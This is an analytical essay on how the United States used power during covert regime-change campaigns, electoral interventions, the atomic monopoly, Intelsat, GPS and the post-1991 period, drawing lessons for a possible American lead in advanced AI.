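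The open attempts succeeded more often than the covert ones. Four of the six succeeded (Lebanon in 1958, the Dominican Republic in 1965, Grenada and Panama), while those in North Korea in 1950 and Libya in 1986 failed. Reviewers quote this rate as 66%, but it rests on only six cases. Libya is a doubtful case, since American officials denied that their air strikes were meant to kill its leader, and without it the rate would be 80%. The higher rate does not prove that open force works better, because the United States, according to O'Rourke, tended to act openly when success mattered most and the drawbacks looked small.

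*Covert Wars, To What End?* (Preble, 2019) quotes O'Rourke's finding that 44 of the 64 covert operations supported authoritarian forces. Many of these forces were fighting other authoritarians, so the figure alone does not show that Washington preferred dictators. But at least six of the operations sought to replace a liberal democracy with an authoritarian government.

### Why Washington kept trying

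O'Rourke argues that the United States pursued regime change for the sake of its security. In her account, it considered regime change when it had a lasting conflict of interest with a government and could identify a plausible replacement, and it acted secretly when it wanted to limit the cost and the risk of escalation. She rejects ideology, business interests and a CIA acting on its own as general explanations, partly because the United States worked against both democracies and dictatorships, and both capitalists and communists.

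Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable 13-3*, praised the book but doubted that its theory was realist. Ryan Grauer asked why changing a state's leader would make much difference if, as realists think, the state's position among other states largely determines its behaviour. He also pointed out that rational officials should learn from failure. After a long run of failures in Eastern Europe, the United States again supported dissidents, in China's Tibet, North Vietnam and Cuba, and failed again. In the last decade of the Cold War it began 16 more covert operations, of which six succeeded.

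O'Rourke replied that officials had realist aims but applied realism poorly when choosing how to pursue them. They expected a friendly leader to change his country's policy, but he then faced the same pressures as the man he had replaced. She conceded that she had not tried to explain in the book why officials failed to learn. She suggested that covert operations let presidents respond to a threat without committing troops, and that small operations tend to grow. She also thought that the United States was rich enough to fail often, and that most of the harm fell on the people it backed.

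That last suggestion matters most for a forecast. On a simple calculation, an attempt that costs c and succeeds with probability p is worth making if success is worth more than c/p. At a cost of 1 and a success rate of 39%, that threshold is about 2.6. If better technology cuts the cost to a quarter and better defences cut the success rate to 20%, the threshold falls to 1.25, so more attempts become worthwhile even though each is less likely to succeed. Jon Lindsay, another of the reviewers, expects modern information technology to have roughly this effect, increasing the number of attempts at influence while making each less effective.

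Preble, then at the Cato Institute, is more skeptical that security was at stake. He points out that who ruled the Dominican Republic in 1965 made little difference to Americans, and he suspects that officials often act because doing nothing looks weak. Declassified files on Chile support his view, since they show that analysts saw no vital American interest there. O'Rourke could answer that officials believed the threat was real, as they did in Guatemala.

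### Levin's count of electoral interventions

O'Rourke's list includes election interference only where Washington was secretly trying to change or choose a government. Dov Levin, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, counts both open and secret interference. *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin 2019) introduced a dataset of attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) to determine the results of other countries' elections between 1946 and 2000. It covers competitive elections for national executive power. Levin found 81 American interventions and 36 Soviet or Russian ones. About two thirds of the total were covert. By his count, one or both powers intervened in about one in nine such elections.

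The American total is more than twice the Soviet one. This is fair evidence that Washington interfered in elections routinely, but weak evidence about which superpower interfered more in other countries' politics. Most competitive elections took place outside the Soviet bloc. In Eastern Europe, where Moscow had the most control, it did not allow elections that its side could lose, so Levin had no interventions to count there. The American archives are also far more open than the Soviet ones.

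Italy in 1948 shows what such an intervention could involve. In the previous national election, in 1946, the Communists and Socialists had together won about 40% of the vote and the Christian Democrats 35%. The two left-wing parties now ran as a single bloc, and Washington feared that they would win. The CIA secretly gave money to the Christian Democrats and other centre parties, while Moscow funded the Communists. Secretary of State Marshall publicly warned that Italy would get no Marshall aid if the Communists won. The United States, Britain and France announced that they favoured returning the disputed city of Trieste to Italy, and Italian Americans sent many letters urging relatives to vote against the left.

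The Christian Democrats won 48.5% of the vote to the left's 31%, and an outright majority in the lower house. Washington's effect on the result is hard to measure because the Catholic Church also campaigned hard for the Christian Democrats, and the communist seizure of power in Czechoslovakia that February had frightened many Italians.

*When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (Levin 2016) compares elections with and without interference. It finds that intervention usually helps the favoured side significantly, by about three percentage points of the vote on average, and that open intervention helps more than covert. In Italy, losing three points would not have put the Christian Democrats behind the left, but it might have deprived them of their majority. The average is open to question because great powers choose which elections to enter, and they may favour close races, or parties that have asked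 for help and know how to use it.

If open threats and promises work better than secret payments, a dominant state may not need the CIA much. Marshall's warning cost nothing to deliver, and it worked because Italy needed the aid, just as American pressure over Suez worked because Britain needed dollars.

Levin's count has also grown with further searching. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin 2025) extends the dataset to 2014 and rechecks the earlier decades for cases he had missed or been unable to confirm. The new version covers a period 25.5% longer but contains 37.4% more interventions. A faster rate of intervention after 2000 could explain some of the difference. The rest would come from cases missing from the first version, which had looked complete.

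### What happened to the target countries

O'Rourke's figures suggest that regime change did not serve even Washington's own interests. Over the following decade, governments that the United States had installed were no less likely to get into a military dispute with it than governments it had left alone. Governments that survived an attempt to overthrow them were considerably more likely to get into one, and they also moved away from American positions at the United Nations. Target countries were also more likely to suffer a civil war or mass killing in the years afterwards, especially where the attempt had failed.

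This last finding is partly unsurprising, because arming rebels is one way to start a civil war. It is also hard to interpret, because the United States did not choose its targets at random. Suppose that 30% of countries in political crisis fall into civil war, compared with 5% of calm ones, and that American interference makes no difference. If 80% of the targets are in crisis but only 10% of other countries are, 25% of the targets will have a civil war, compared with 7.5% of the rest. Interference would then appear to more than triple the risk. Researchers can adjust for poverty, earlier violence and other things they can measure, but not for everything that led the CIA to see a country as vulnerable.

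*Commercial Imperialism?* (Berger, Easterly, Nunn and Satyanath, 2013) reduced this problem by comparing each country's trade in years when a leader installed or propped up by the CIA held power with its trade in other years. Imports from the United States were roughly 30% higher in the years of CIA backing, while exports to the United States did not change. The extra imports were mostly goods that American industry was relatively bad at producing, and foreign governments seem to have bought many of them directly. This pattern suggests that those governments bought American goods in return for CIA support. If trade had simply become easier, exports to the United States should have risen too, and Americans should have sold more of what they made best.

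O'Rourke, by contrast, found that newly installed governments did not increase their trade with the United States. The two findings may be compatible, since Berger and his colleagues also counted support for leaders already in office, and a rise in imports alone might not show up in a figure for total trade. Berger's result suggests that American exporters benefited at a country's expense once its leader depended on the CIA, but it does not prove that Washington intervened for commercial reasons.

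In *The Consequences of CIA-Sponsored Regime Change in Latin America* (2023), Samuel Absher, Robin Grier and Kevin Grier compared each of five countries, including Brazil and Chile, with a "synthetic" twin. The twin was a weighted average of other countries that had closely matched the target's income or democracy score before the intervention. The gap that opened afterwards is their estimate of the intervention's effect. They found moderate falls in income per person and large falls in democracy, the rule of law and civil liberties.

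A synthetic twin matches a country's past but may not share the crisis that preceded the coup. Chile's economy was already in crisis by 1973, so no mixture of calmer countries would show how it would have fared if Allende had stayed in power. The income estimates are therefore less reliable than those for democracy, which fell because generals closed congresses and banned parties. But even the democracy estimates cover the effect of the whole change of regime, and the CIA's share of that effect depends on whether the generals would have acted without American encouragement.

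Interference in elections may also do lasting damage. According to HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections*, Levin found that it can increase domestic terrorism, even after allowing for other causes. All these studies have selection problems to some degree, and none found that people in the target countries clearly gained. Defenders of the operations could reply that the relevant comparison is with communist rule, which the studies do not measure. That is a serious argument for Italy in 1948, but for Brazil or Chile it assumes that communist rule was the likely alternative.

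### Congressional attention as a restraint

Several lists show that covert intervention was most frequent in the 1950s and 1960s, fell to its lowest point in the mid-to-late 1970s and rose again under President Reagan. The reforms that Congress made after the scandals of the early 1970s do not easily explain the fall. Nedal and Schramm (2025), in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, point out that it began before the reforms of 1973 to 1975, and that the rise under Reagan came while many of the new rules were still in force.

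They argue that presidents held back from secret operations when members of Congress were paying attention to the CIA, regardless of the rules, because one speech or leak could expose an operation. In the 1950s most members preferred not to know what the CIA was doing. From the late 1960s, Vietnam and revelations of CIA activity inside the United States made them more curious.

To measure attention, Nedal and Schramm collected about 1.8 million congressional floor speeches from 1945 to 1991 and picked out those that mentioned the CIA or intelligence. A computer model sorted these into ten topics by which words tended to appear together, and one of the topics was oversight of the agencies. Their measure is the share of all speeches in a year that concerned oversight. They then tested whether this share predicted new covert operations, using O'Rourke's cases and every country that Washington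 could have targeted.

With other conditions held at typical values, a new operation against a given country was less than a third as likely in a high-attention year (the 90th percentile) as in a low-attention year (the 10th percentile). Whether the opposing party controlled Congress made no clear difference. The result for attention also held when each year was treated as a single observation, which is the fairer test because attention varies by year and not by target.

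That test can draw on only about forty years, and much else changed during them. The Vietnam War made Congress more attentive and probably made presidents warier of intervening abroad, while better relations with Moscow gave them fewer reasons to do so. Nedal and Schramm accept that the statistics alone do not establish cause, so for that they rely on records of what officials said to each other, especially about Angola.

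Portugal's dictatorship fell in 1974, and three armed movements competed to rule its colony Angola. President Ford and Henry Kissinger wanted to stop the MPLA, which had Soviet and Cuban support, by secretly helping its two opponents, the FNLA and UNITA. But a law of December 1974 required the administration to report covert operations to six congressional committees, and the Church Committee was beginning its work. In February 1975 Kissinger said there would be no new covert operations until this problem was solved. That June, William Colby, the CIA's director, warned Ford about "leakage and scandal" and suggested giving the two movements money to buy their own weapons.

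The operation went ahead that summer, but on a smaller scale than Kissinger wanted. In September he complained that in 1960 the CIA would have won, and Colby agreed, explaining that "we have to tip-toe through the tulips with Congress". Congress cut off the money that winter and passed a broader ban, the Clark Amendment, in June 1976. The MPLA took power. Under President Carter, a CIA paper on helping UNITA listed the likely dispute with Congress as the first drawback, ahead of any risk of escalation. Congress lifted the ban only in 1985, after Reagan had publicly campaigned for its repeal.

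Angola is good evidence that Congress restrained the executive before it had passed any law about Angola. It is weaker evidence that attention mattered more than rules. The six committees that annoyed Kissinger existed because of a formal rule, and Colby feared leaks partly because that rule had given so many people access to the secret. Nedal and Schramm say that the rules worked only while members cared, which fits the 1980s well. Congress reduced the number of committees to two in 1980, and its attention faded for several years.

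Restraint in Washington also had limited benefits for Angolans. The Ford administration relied more on South Africa, France and other countries to supply the forces it could not support itself, and the civil war continued intermittently until 2002. In Panama, senior officials under President George H. W. Bush complained that Congress had obstructed their covert plans to remove Manuel Noriega, and in December 1989 Bush invaded the country openly, with little objection from Congress. In Afghanistan, members of Congress pressed for a larger secret war. Nedal and Schramm reply that officials in that case still feared publicity. That may be true, but it shows that attention threatened secrecy, not that it reduced intervention.

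Congress also tends to pay less attention when its attention is most needed. It became more deferential after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and scholars cited by Nedal and Schramm find that it generally defers to presidents when foreign threats seem greater. A close AI race with China could therefore weaken this restraint well before either side won.

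## Conduct during earlier American technology leads

For four years after August 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. This is the closest precedent for the lead that advanced AI might give the country, because a new technology had suddenly produced a great military advantage and the main rival was working hard to catch up. The United States later led in nuclear power, communications satellites and satellite navigation, and shared each of them to some degree.

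### The atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The American arsenal was very small at first. The official counts below come from the US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and the higher ones come from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by NRDC, an American environmental group.

| Year | Official count | NRDC count |
|---|---|---|
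| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The US nuclear stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

Some people, including the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it could build an atomic bomb (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). In 1949, the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept international control of atomic energy or lose its atomic plants to American bombs. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had often sided with pacifists, wanted Washington to threaten war. He argued that a far more destructive war was certain once both sides had the bomb. Aschenbrenner's plan for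 AI is much milder, but he would also use a temporary lead to make other countries accept a system of control.

Other officials hoped to use the bomb as leverage in negotiations. In July 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought Washington should refuse to cooperate on atomic energy until the Soviet Union liberalised its political system. By September he had given this up as unrealistic. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, also became more willing to negotiate when he found the bomb was not helping him in talks with Moscow.

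President Truman never adopted preventive war as a policy. The clearest rejections came in 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949 had made the question more urgent. That April, NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy, argued that a surprise attack would probably not force Moscow to surrender and that many Americans would find it repugnant. In August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned his speech. The air force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, for similar remarks to a reporter. Truman said in a national broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

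The most serious crisis of the monopoly years began in June 1948, when Soviet forces blocked the land routes to West Berlin. Truman supplied the city by air instead of sending the armed convoy that his commander in Germany had suggested. In July Washington sent about sixty B-29 bombers to Britain, and newspapers reported that they could carry atomic bombs. The air force had not modified these aircraft to do so, and no bombs went with them. The same month Truman refused to transfer the atomic bombs from civilian to military custody, telling his advisers that this was not an ordinary weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people. In September he told his defence secretary that he prayed he would never have to decide to use it again, but would do so if necessary.

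### Why the United States held back

Military weakness explains much of this restraint. The United States had few bombs, had sent most of its wartime army home, and did not know where many Soviet atomic plants were. Zaidi and Dafoe think an attack would probably have started a general war in which Soviet troops occupied Western Europe for at least a year. The Soviet Union could therefore deter the United States without atomic bombs by threatening American allies. The atomic monopoly was never close to a decisive strategic advantage, so it gives little evidence of how the United States would behave if it had one.

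Overconfidence also made an attack seem less urgent. Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to catch up. He was relying partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that a trust run by the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the output. Two leading science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries might need only four years, which proved about right. Public support for preventive war didn't grow much until after 1950, when the monopoly had already ended. If the leader in an AI race knew it was only months ahead, the pressure to act early could be much stronger.

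It is harder to tell how much moral objections mattered. By 1953 the United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons, probably about ten times as many as the Soviet Union. It no longer lacked bombs or expected a long monopoly, and it still did not attack. But an attack would also have been more dangerous by then, because Soviet forces could destroy European cities as well as occupy them. The United States never had a chance to attack the Soviet Union without risking heavy losses, so its moral objections were never really tested. Truman's remarks during the Berlin crisis are good evidence that he had some, although he had already approved the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

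### The Baruch Plan

Washington's main alternative to keeping the monopoly was to place atomic energy under international control. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published a detailed scheme in March 1946, much of it the work of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American proposal at the United Nations. Baruch changed the scheme in several ways. He presented his version on 14 June, telling delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a very different plan.

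| Issue | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A UN authority would run all uranium mines and dangerous plants | The authority would run only dangerous activities, and private firms could mine and refine | States would keep their own plants |
| First step | Gradual disclosure and transfer | A survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
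| American bombs | Transfer to the authority in the last stage | Disposal in the last stage | Destruction within three months |
| Violations | Early warning and cooperation among states | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly by atomic attack | Penalties under each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Left open | No veto on atomic matters | Veto on all atomic matters |

Acheson and Lilienthal's group had tried to make the system safe even if it collapsed. The UN authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country could seize them all. The group relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history of the report. Baruch's emphasis on punishment moved the argument to the veto, which probably mattered less than he thought. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that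 if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, whatever the voting rules.

The order of the steps was a much more serious problem. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits at the start, while the United States could keep making bombs for most of the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which Moscow held only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. Soviet officials also feared that inspectors would find targets for American bombers, and that the United States would in practice control a UN authority.

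Suppose that Moscow would gain 10 if the plan were completed, but would lose 20 if Washington learned Soviet secrets and then withdrew. Moscow should accept only if it thinks the chance of withdrawal, q, is below one in three, since (1 − q) × 10 exceeds q × 20 only when q is less than 1/3. Even a sincere American government could have failed to persuade Moscow that the risk was that low. A country leading in AI would have the same difficulty if it asked other countries to accept inspections first and promised to share the benefits later.

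Some of the Americans behind the offer were more sincere than others. The foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a later House Foreign Affairs Committee study, calls the offer "an early, serious attempt" at international control. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the Acheson-Lilienthal report was a sincere proposal, but they do not think Baruch tried hard to reach a deal. He and his advisers expected the United States to stay ahead for decades, so they preferred no agreement to one that required real concessions. By mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. That July, during the talks, it also tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific.

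The Soviet government was no more sincere. Joseph Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. When the UN commission voted in December 1946, ten members supported the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That was one cause, but the plan also required the weaker side to give up much of its protection first.

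The Baruch Plan is therefore only modest evidence of American restraint. Some influential Americans were willing to give up the nuclear monopoly, which is unusual for a leading power. But the government as a whole never offered terms that would have left it vulnerable if Moscow cheated, and probably no other government would have either.

### Britain and the McMahon Act

Britain started serious work on an atomic bomb before the United States did, and later sent its scientists to join the American project. President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed at Quebec in 1943 that neither country would use the bomb against third countries without the other's consent. In 1944 they agreed to continue full cooperation after the war. Truman made a similar promise to the British and Canadian prime ministers in November 1945.

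Congress ended most of this cooperation with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The act placed atomic energy under a civilian commission and made it illegal to share information about weapons or the production of their fuel with any foreign country, including Britain. Few members of Congress knew about the secret wartime agreements, and McMahon later told Churchill he would have written a different law if he had seen them. News of Soviet spying early that year, including the arrest of the British physicist Alan Nunn May, had also made Congress more protective.

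The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb. A year later it gave up its right to be consulted before the Americans used theirs and let the United States have most of the available uranium in return for a limited exchange of information. Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. Congress relaxed the law on sharing nuclear information in 1958, and the two governments signed an agreement, still in force, to share weapons designs.

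Washington had some reason for caution, since Klaus Fuchs, another scientist from the British team, had given the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb. Even so, it broke its promises to its closest ally within about a year of the war's end, and became generous again only when Britain had its own weapons and something to trade. This did not require bad faith, because a president had made the promises in secret and Congress, unaware of them, passed a law that broke them. The same could happen to allies that rely on private assurances about access to AI.

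### Atoms for Peace and the price of protection

By the early 1950s the United States could no longer keep nuclear technology to itself. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) describes how the UN commission that had debated the Baruch Plan dissolved in 1952 and governments set up the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear material contribute some of it to an international agency for peaceful use. Congress changed the law in 1954 to allow nuclear exports, and the United States signed agreements with dozens of countries, which received research reactors, fuel and training if they promised not to make weapons and accepted inspections.

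Weaker non-allied states benefited as well as allies, and Iran, Pakistan and India all received help. Washington acted partly to win over neutral countries before Moscow did, and American firms wanted to sell reactors. The programme also spread knowledge that some countries later used for weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water.

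The United States was much stricter about weapons, even with allies. In 1954, West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, as part of the arrangement that let it rearm and join NATO. Its leaders still had some interest in them, and discussed producing them jointly with France and Italy in 1957 and 1958. The United States stationed nuclear weapons in West Germany under American control and for several years considered a shared NATO nuclear force, but dropped the idea in the mid-1960s. It then negotiated the Nonproliferation Treaty with the Soviet Union, and West Germany signed in 1969. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gene Gerzhoy, 2015) argues that West Germany accepted these limits largely because it feared losing American protection.

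South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops. It planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. American officials threatened to hold up loans for a power reactor and warned that the whole relationship, including military ties, was at risk. South Korea joined the Nonproliferation Treaty in 1975 and cancelled the French purchase in early 1976.

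Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme lasted longer. Washington pressed Taiwan to stop in the 1970s and finally forced it to in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States. By then the United States had ended its defence treaty with Taiwan. It still sold Taiwan weapons but no longer promised to fight for it, so Taiwan gave up the programme with less American protection than it had when Washington first pressed it to stop.

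American protection probably made all three countries safer than they would have been alone, and a world with fewer nuclear states is probably safer too. But it also kept them dependent. Washington had the most success stopping allies from building nuclear weapons when they needed its troops, loans or reactor fuel. France built a bomb despite American disapproval, and from 1969 Washington quietly tolerated Israel's undeclared weapons. A country leading in AI might offer allies a similar arrangement, protecting them while asking them not to develop the most powerful systems themselves.

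### Intelsat

The United States was more willing to share control of communications satellites. In 1964 it joined Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in founding Intelsat, an international organisation that owned and ran a global satellite system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, reports that members invested and voted in proportion to their expected use of the system. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5% however many countries joined.

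The fourteen most important kinds of decision required another 12.5% of the votes on top of the American majority, and therefore some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after sixty days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so if those three voted with the United States, Europe could delay such a decision but not block it. Comsat, an American company, managed the system. In return, members got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to Intelsat's inventions.

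The Europeans accepted these terms because they could not yet build a rival system, but they made Washington promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American share at 40% and transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979. This is the clearest case here of the United States giving up control. It had expected its technical lead to shrink, and had secured several years of dominance by promising to give some of it up later. An AI leader that expected its lead to grow would have less reason to make such a promise.

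The United States shared satellite communications through Intelsat partly out of self-interest. Forethought stresses that Washington could have built a system alone and faced little foreign pressure to share one. But it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in poorer countries, and it needed other governments to permit ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. It kept poorer countries out of the founding talks because they were likely to want one vote per country. They could join later and benefited from rules against charging them higher prices, but they had little say in the design.

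Washington also used its control of rockets to protect Intelsat. In the 1970s, it agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and German communications satellite, only on the condition that its owners not use it commercially. This helped persuade European governments to develop their own rocket, Ariane. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, partly because it faced more competition and partly because the end of the Cold War had reduced American interest in using satellites to win over poorer countries.

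### GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a network of satellites whose signals let a receiver calculate its location. The US Defense Department began developing it in 1973 for military use. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. President Reagan then promised that civilian aircraft of all countries could use GPS free of charge once the system was ready.

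The military deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate so that enemies would not benefit from it as much as American forces. Civilian receivers could be wrong by about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this practice in May 2000, and typical errors fell to between 10 and 20 metres. The United States lost very little by opening the system fully, because ground stations were already broadcasting corrections that removed most of the added error, and the military had shown that it could deny the signal in a particular region. American companies also wanted a better service to sell equipment for.

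People in other countries benefit from GPS without paying for the satellites, but their governments have no vote on how the United States runs it. When the European Union planned its own system, Galileo, the Pentagon urged NATO defence ministers in 2001 to consider the danger to military signals. The two sides settled the dispute in 2004, and Europe went ahead with Galileo. Russia and China also run their own systems, because they did not want their forces to depend on a signal that the United States could deny them.

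### The cases compared

| Case | Size of the American lead | Who got access | Terms | Who kept control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945–49 | Monopoly for four years | Nobody | Baruch Plan: Soviet disclosure first, American disarmament last | United States |
| Bomb research with Britain | Seven years between the first tests | Britain, until 1946 and again from 1958 | Renewed once Britain had its own weapons | Each country over its own weapons |
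| Atoms for Peace, from 1953 | Large at first, with growing competition | Dozens of allied and non-allied countries | Peaceful use and inspections | Shared, with American influence through fuel supply |
| Nuclear protection of allies | Overwhelming compared with the allies | Protection for West Germany, South Korea and, until 1980, Taiwan | No nuclear weapons of their own | United States |
| Intelsat, 1964–73 | Large lead in satellites and a Western monopoly on launches | Founding allies, then many other countries | Investment, and votes in proportion to use | United States, then the members jointly |
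| GPS | Large, until other systems matured | Everyone | Free, with a less accurate civilian signal until 2000 | United States |

The United States shared technology most readily when the technology was civilian and when the country gained from having more users. It kept control of anything that could decide a war. Allies did better than other countries in the Intelsat negotiations, but the United States still withheld information it had promised Britain and refused South Korea permission to build a nuclear bomb. The Soviet Union received only an offer, which it had good reasons to refuse.

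These cases are an imperfect guide to AI because the same AI system can be both a commercial product and a weapon. The United States could use inspections to keep civilian nuclear power separate from weapons fairly well, and it could degrade the civilian GPS signal while its own forces used a better one. It might try something similar with AI by selling weaker models abroad and keeping the strongest at home.

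Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, thinks the nuclear comparison is useful because the most advanced AI depends on scarce physical equipment. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), he notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes, while many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies. He proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if they accept international inspections, much as Atoms for Peace offered reactors in return for promises and inspections. He concedes that this would work less well if developers learned to build powerful systems with much less computing power. Supply controls can also fail, as Groves's attempt to corner the uranium supply did when the Soviet Union found enough ore and improved its methods.

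Allies may have more influence over AI than they had over the bomb or Intelsat. As Forethought points out, the United States depends on a Taiwanese company, TSMC, to make the most advanced chips and on a Dutch one, ASML, for the machines that make them. This should improve the terms allies can get, but only while the dependence lasts. Forethought's later proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, favours a project modelled largely on Intelsat, with a monopoly on developing AI that matches human abilities. The project would also need safeguards to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Intelsat is no guide to that danger, because nobody could have used its satellites to take over a government.

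Some of the conditions that restrained Washington in the 1940s may not apply to AI. The United States had to build bombs one at a time, but a developer can copy a trained AI system onto as many suitable chips as it has, so a shortage of weapons might not last long. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more nuclear weapons bring little benefit once a state can retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which a larger lead in AI stops being useful. The United States could accept nuclear limits in 1972 partly because neither side expected to gain much from a few hundred more missiles. It might be less willing to accept limits on AI if each advance could increase its power.

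Katzke and Futerman argue that if China or Russia expected an American AI project to destroy their ability to retaliate, they might attack its data centres before it was finished. The Soviet Union had no realistic way to bomb American atomic plants in 1946, but China and Russia could reach American data centres today with missiles or cyberattacks. The United States might therefore have to choose between slowing down and risking a war to keep its lead, a choice Truman did not face.

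## Conduct after the loss of a rival in 1991

During most of the earlier technology leads, the Soviet Union could hurt the United States or its allies, or at least compete with it for other countries' support. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. American laws, elections and alliances stayed much the same, but the strongest outside constraint on Washington was gone. The years that followed are the closest the record comes to a test of how the United States behaves with fewer constraints.

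Ikenberry and colleagues note that the United States was already the strongest state during the Cold War and that its lead then grew. Monteiro reports that by 2011 it accounted for close to half of the world's military spending. The period is still an imperfect test of how an AI-dominant United States would behave, because the American lead grew through a rival's collapse rather than a sudden increase in American power. Russia also kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so the United States was never free to attack it, and the period is most informative about American conduct toward weaker non-allied states.

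### Interventions before and after

The Military Intervention Project at Tufts University lists the occasions on which the United States threatened, displayed or used military force abroad. A war and the sending of an aircraft carrier to frighten a government each count as one case. *Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (Kushi and Toft, 2023) reports almost 400 interventions between 1776 and 2019. Half came after 1949, and over a quarter came after the Cold War. According to Responsible Statecraft (2022), 34% of the total were in Latin America and the Caribbean and 13% were in Europe and Central Asia.

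Tufts Now (2023), the university's news site, reports 114 interventions after 1989. That leaves about 82 between 1950 and 1989, or roughly two a year, compared with 3.8 a year over the next three decades.

How much the rate of intervention rose depends heavily on how an intervention is defined. *Why is America Addicted to Foreign Interventions?* (Toft 2018) counts 46 interventions from 1948 to 1991 and 188 from 1992 to 2017, a sevenfold rise in the yearly rate. An early description of the project, the Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Intervention Project (MIP)*, gave a total of over 500 since 1776, with more than a third after 1999. The later version of the data has 393, with only 72 since 2000, so the researchers must have removed or merged more than half of the recent cases. Every version shows an increase, but the near doubling in the later data is a safer figure than the sevenfold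 rise.

The United States also acted with partners more often. *Empire by Numbers* (2025), an essay on a book by Toft and Kushi, reports that over 75% of interventions up to the end of the Cold War were unilateral, compared with 57.7% since 1990. But interventions overall became more frequent, so if the 75% share held for the Cold War itself, unilateral interventions still rose from about 1.5 a year to 2.2.

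The essay adds that the United States and its opponents used similar levels of hostility during the Cold War, but that the United States used higher levels than its opponents afterwards. It infers that most American wars were imperial wars of choice. That inference goes too far, because a weak country facing the United States has good reason not to escalate, whoever started the dispute.

### Testing the change statistically

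A simple comparison of averages can mislead, because one intervention often leads to another. A single crisis might produce a cluster of cases over several years and look like a lasting change. Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, tried to deal with this. They used the project's data to compare 1945–1990 with the years after 1990, and fitted what statisticians call ARIMAX models. A simplified model of this type is

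yₜ = a + f·yₜ₋₁ + h·eₜ₋₁ + b·Pₜ + c·Xₜ + eₜ,

where yₜ is the number of interventions in year t and yₜ₋₁ is the number in the year before. The term eₜ is the part of the year's total that the model cannot explain, and last year's unexplained part, eₜ₋₁, may still have an effect. P is 0 under bipolarity and 1 under unipolarity, and X stands for other possible causes. If the series drifts over time, researchers can model the change from year to year instead of the level.

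Suppose that b, the number of interest, is 1 and f is 0.5. The end of bipolarity then adds one intervention in the first year and 1.5 in the second, because half of the first year's increase carries over. The increase eventually settles at b/(1 − f), or two a year.

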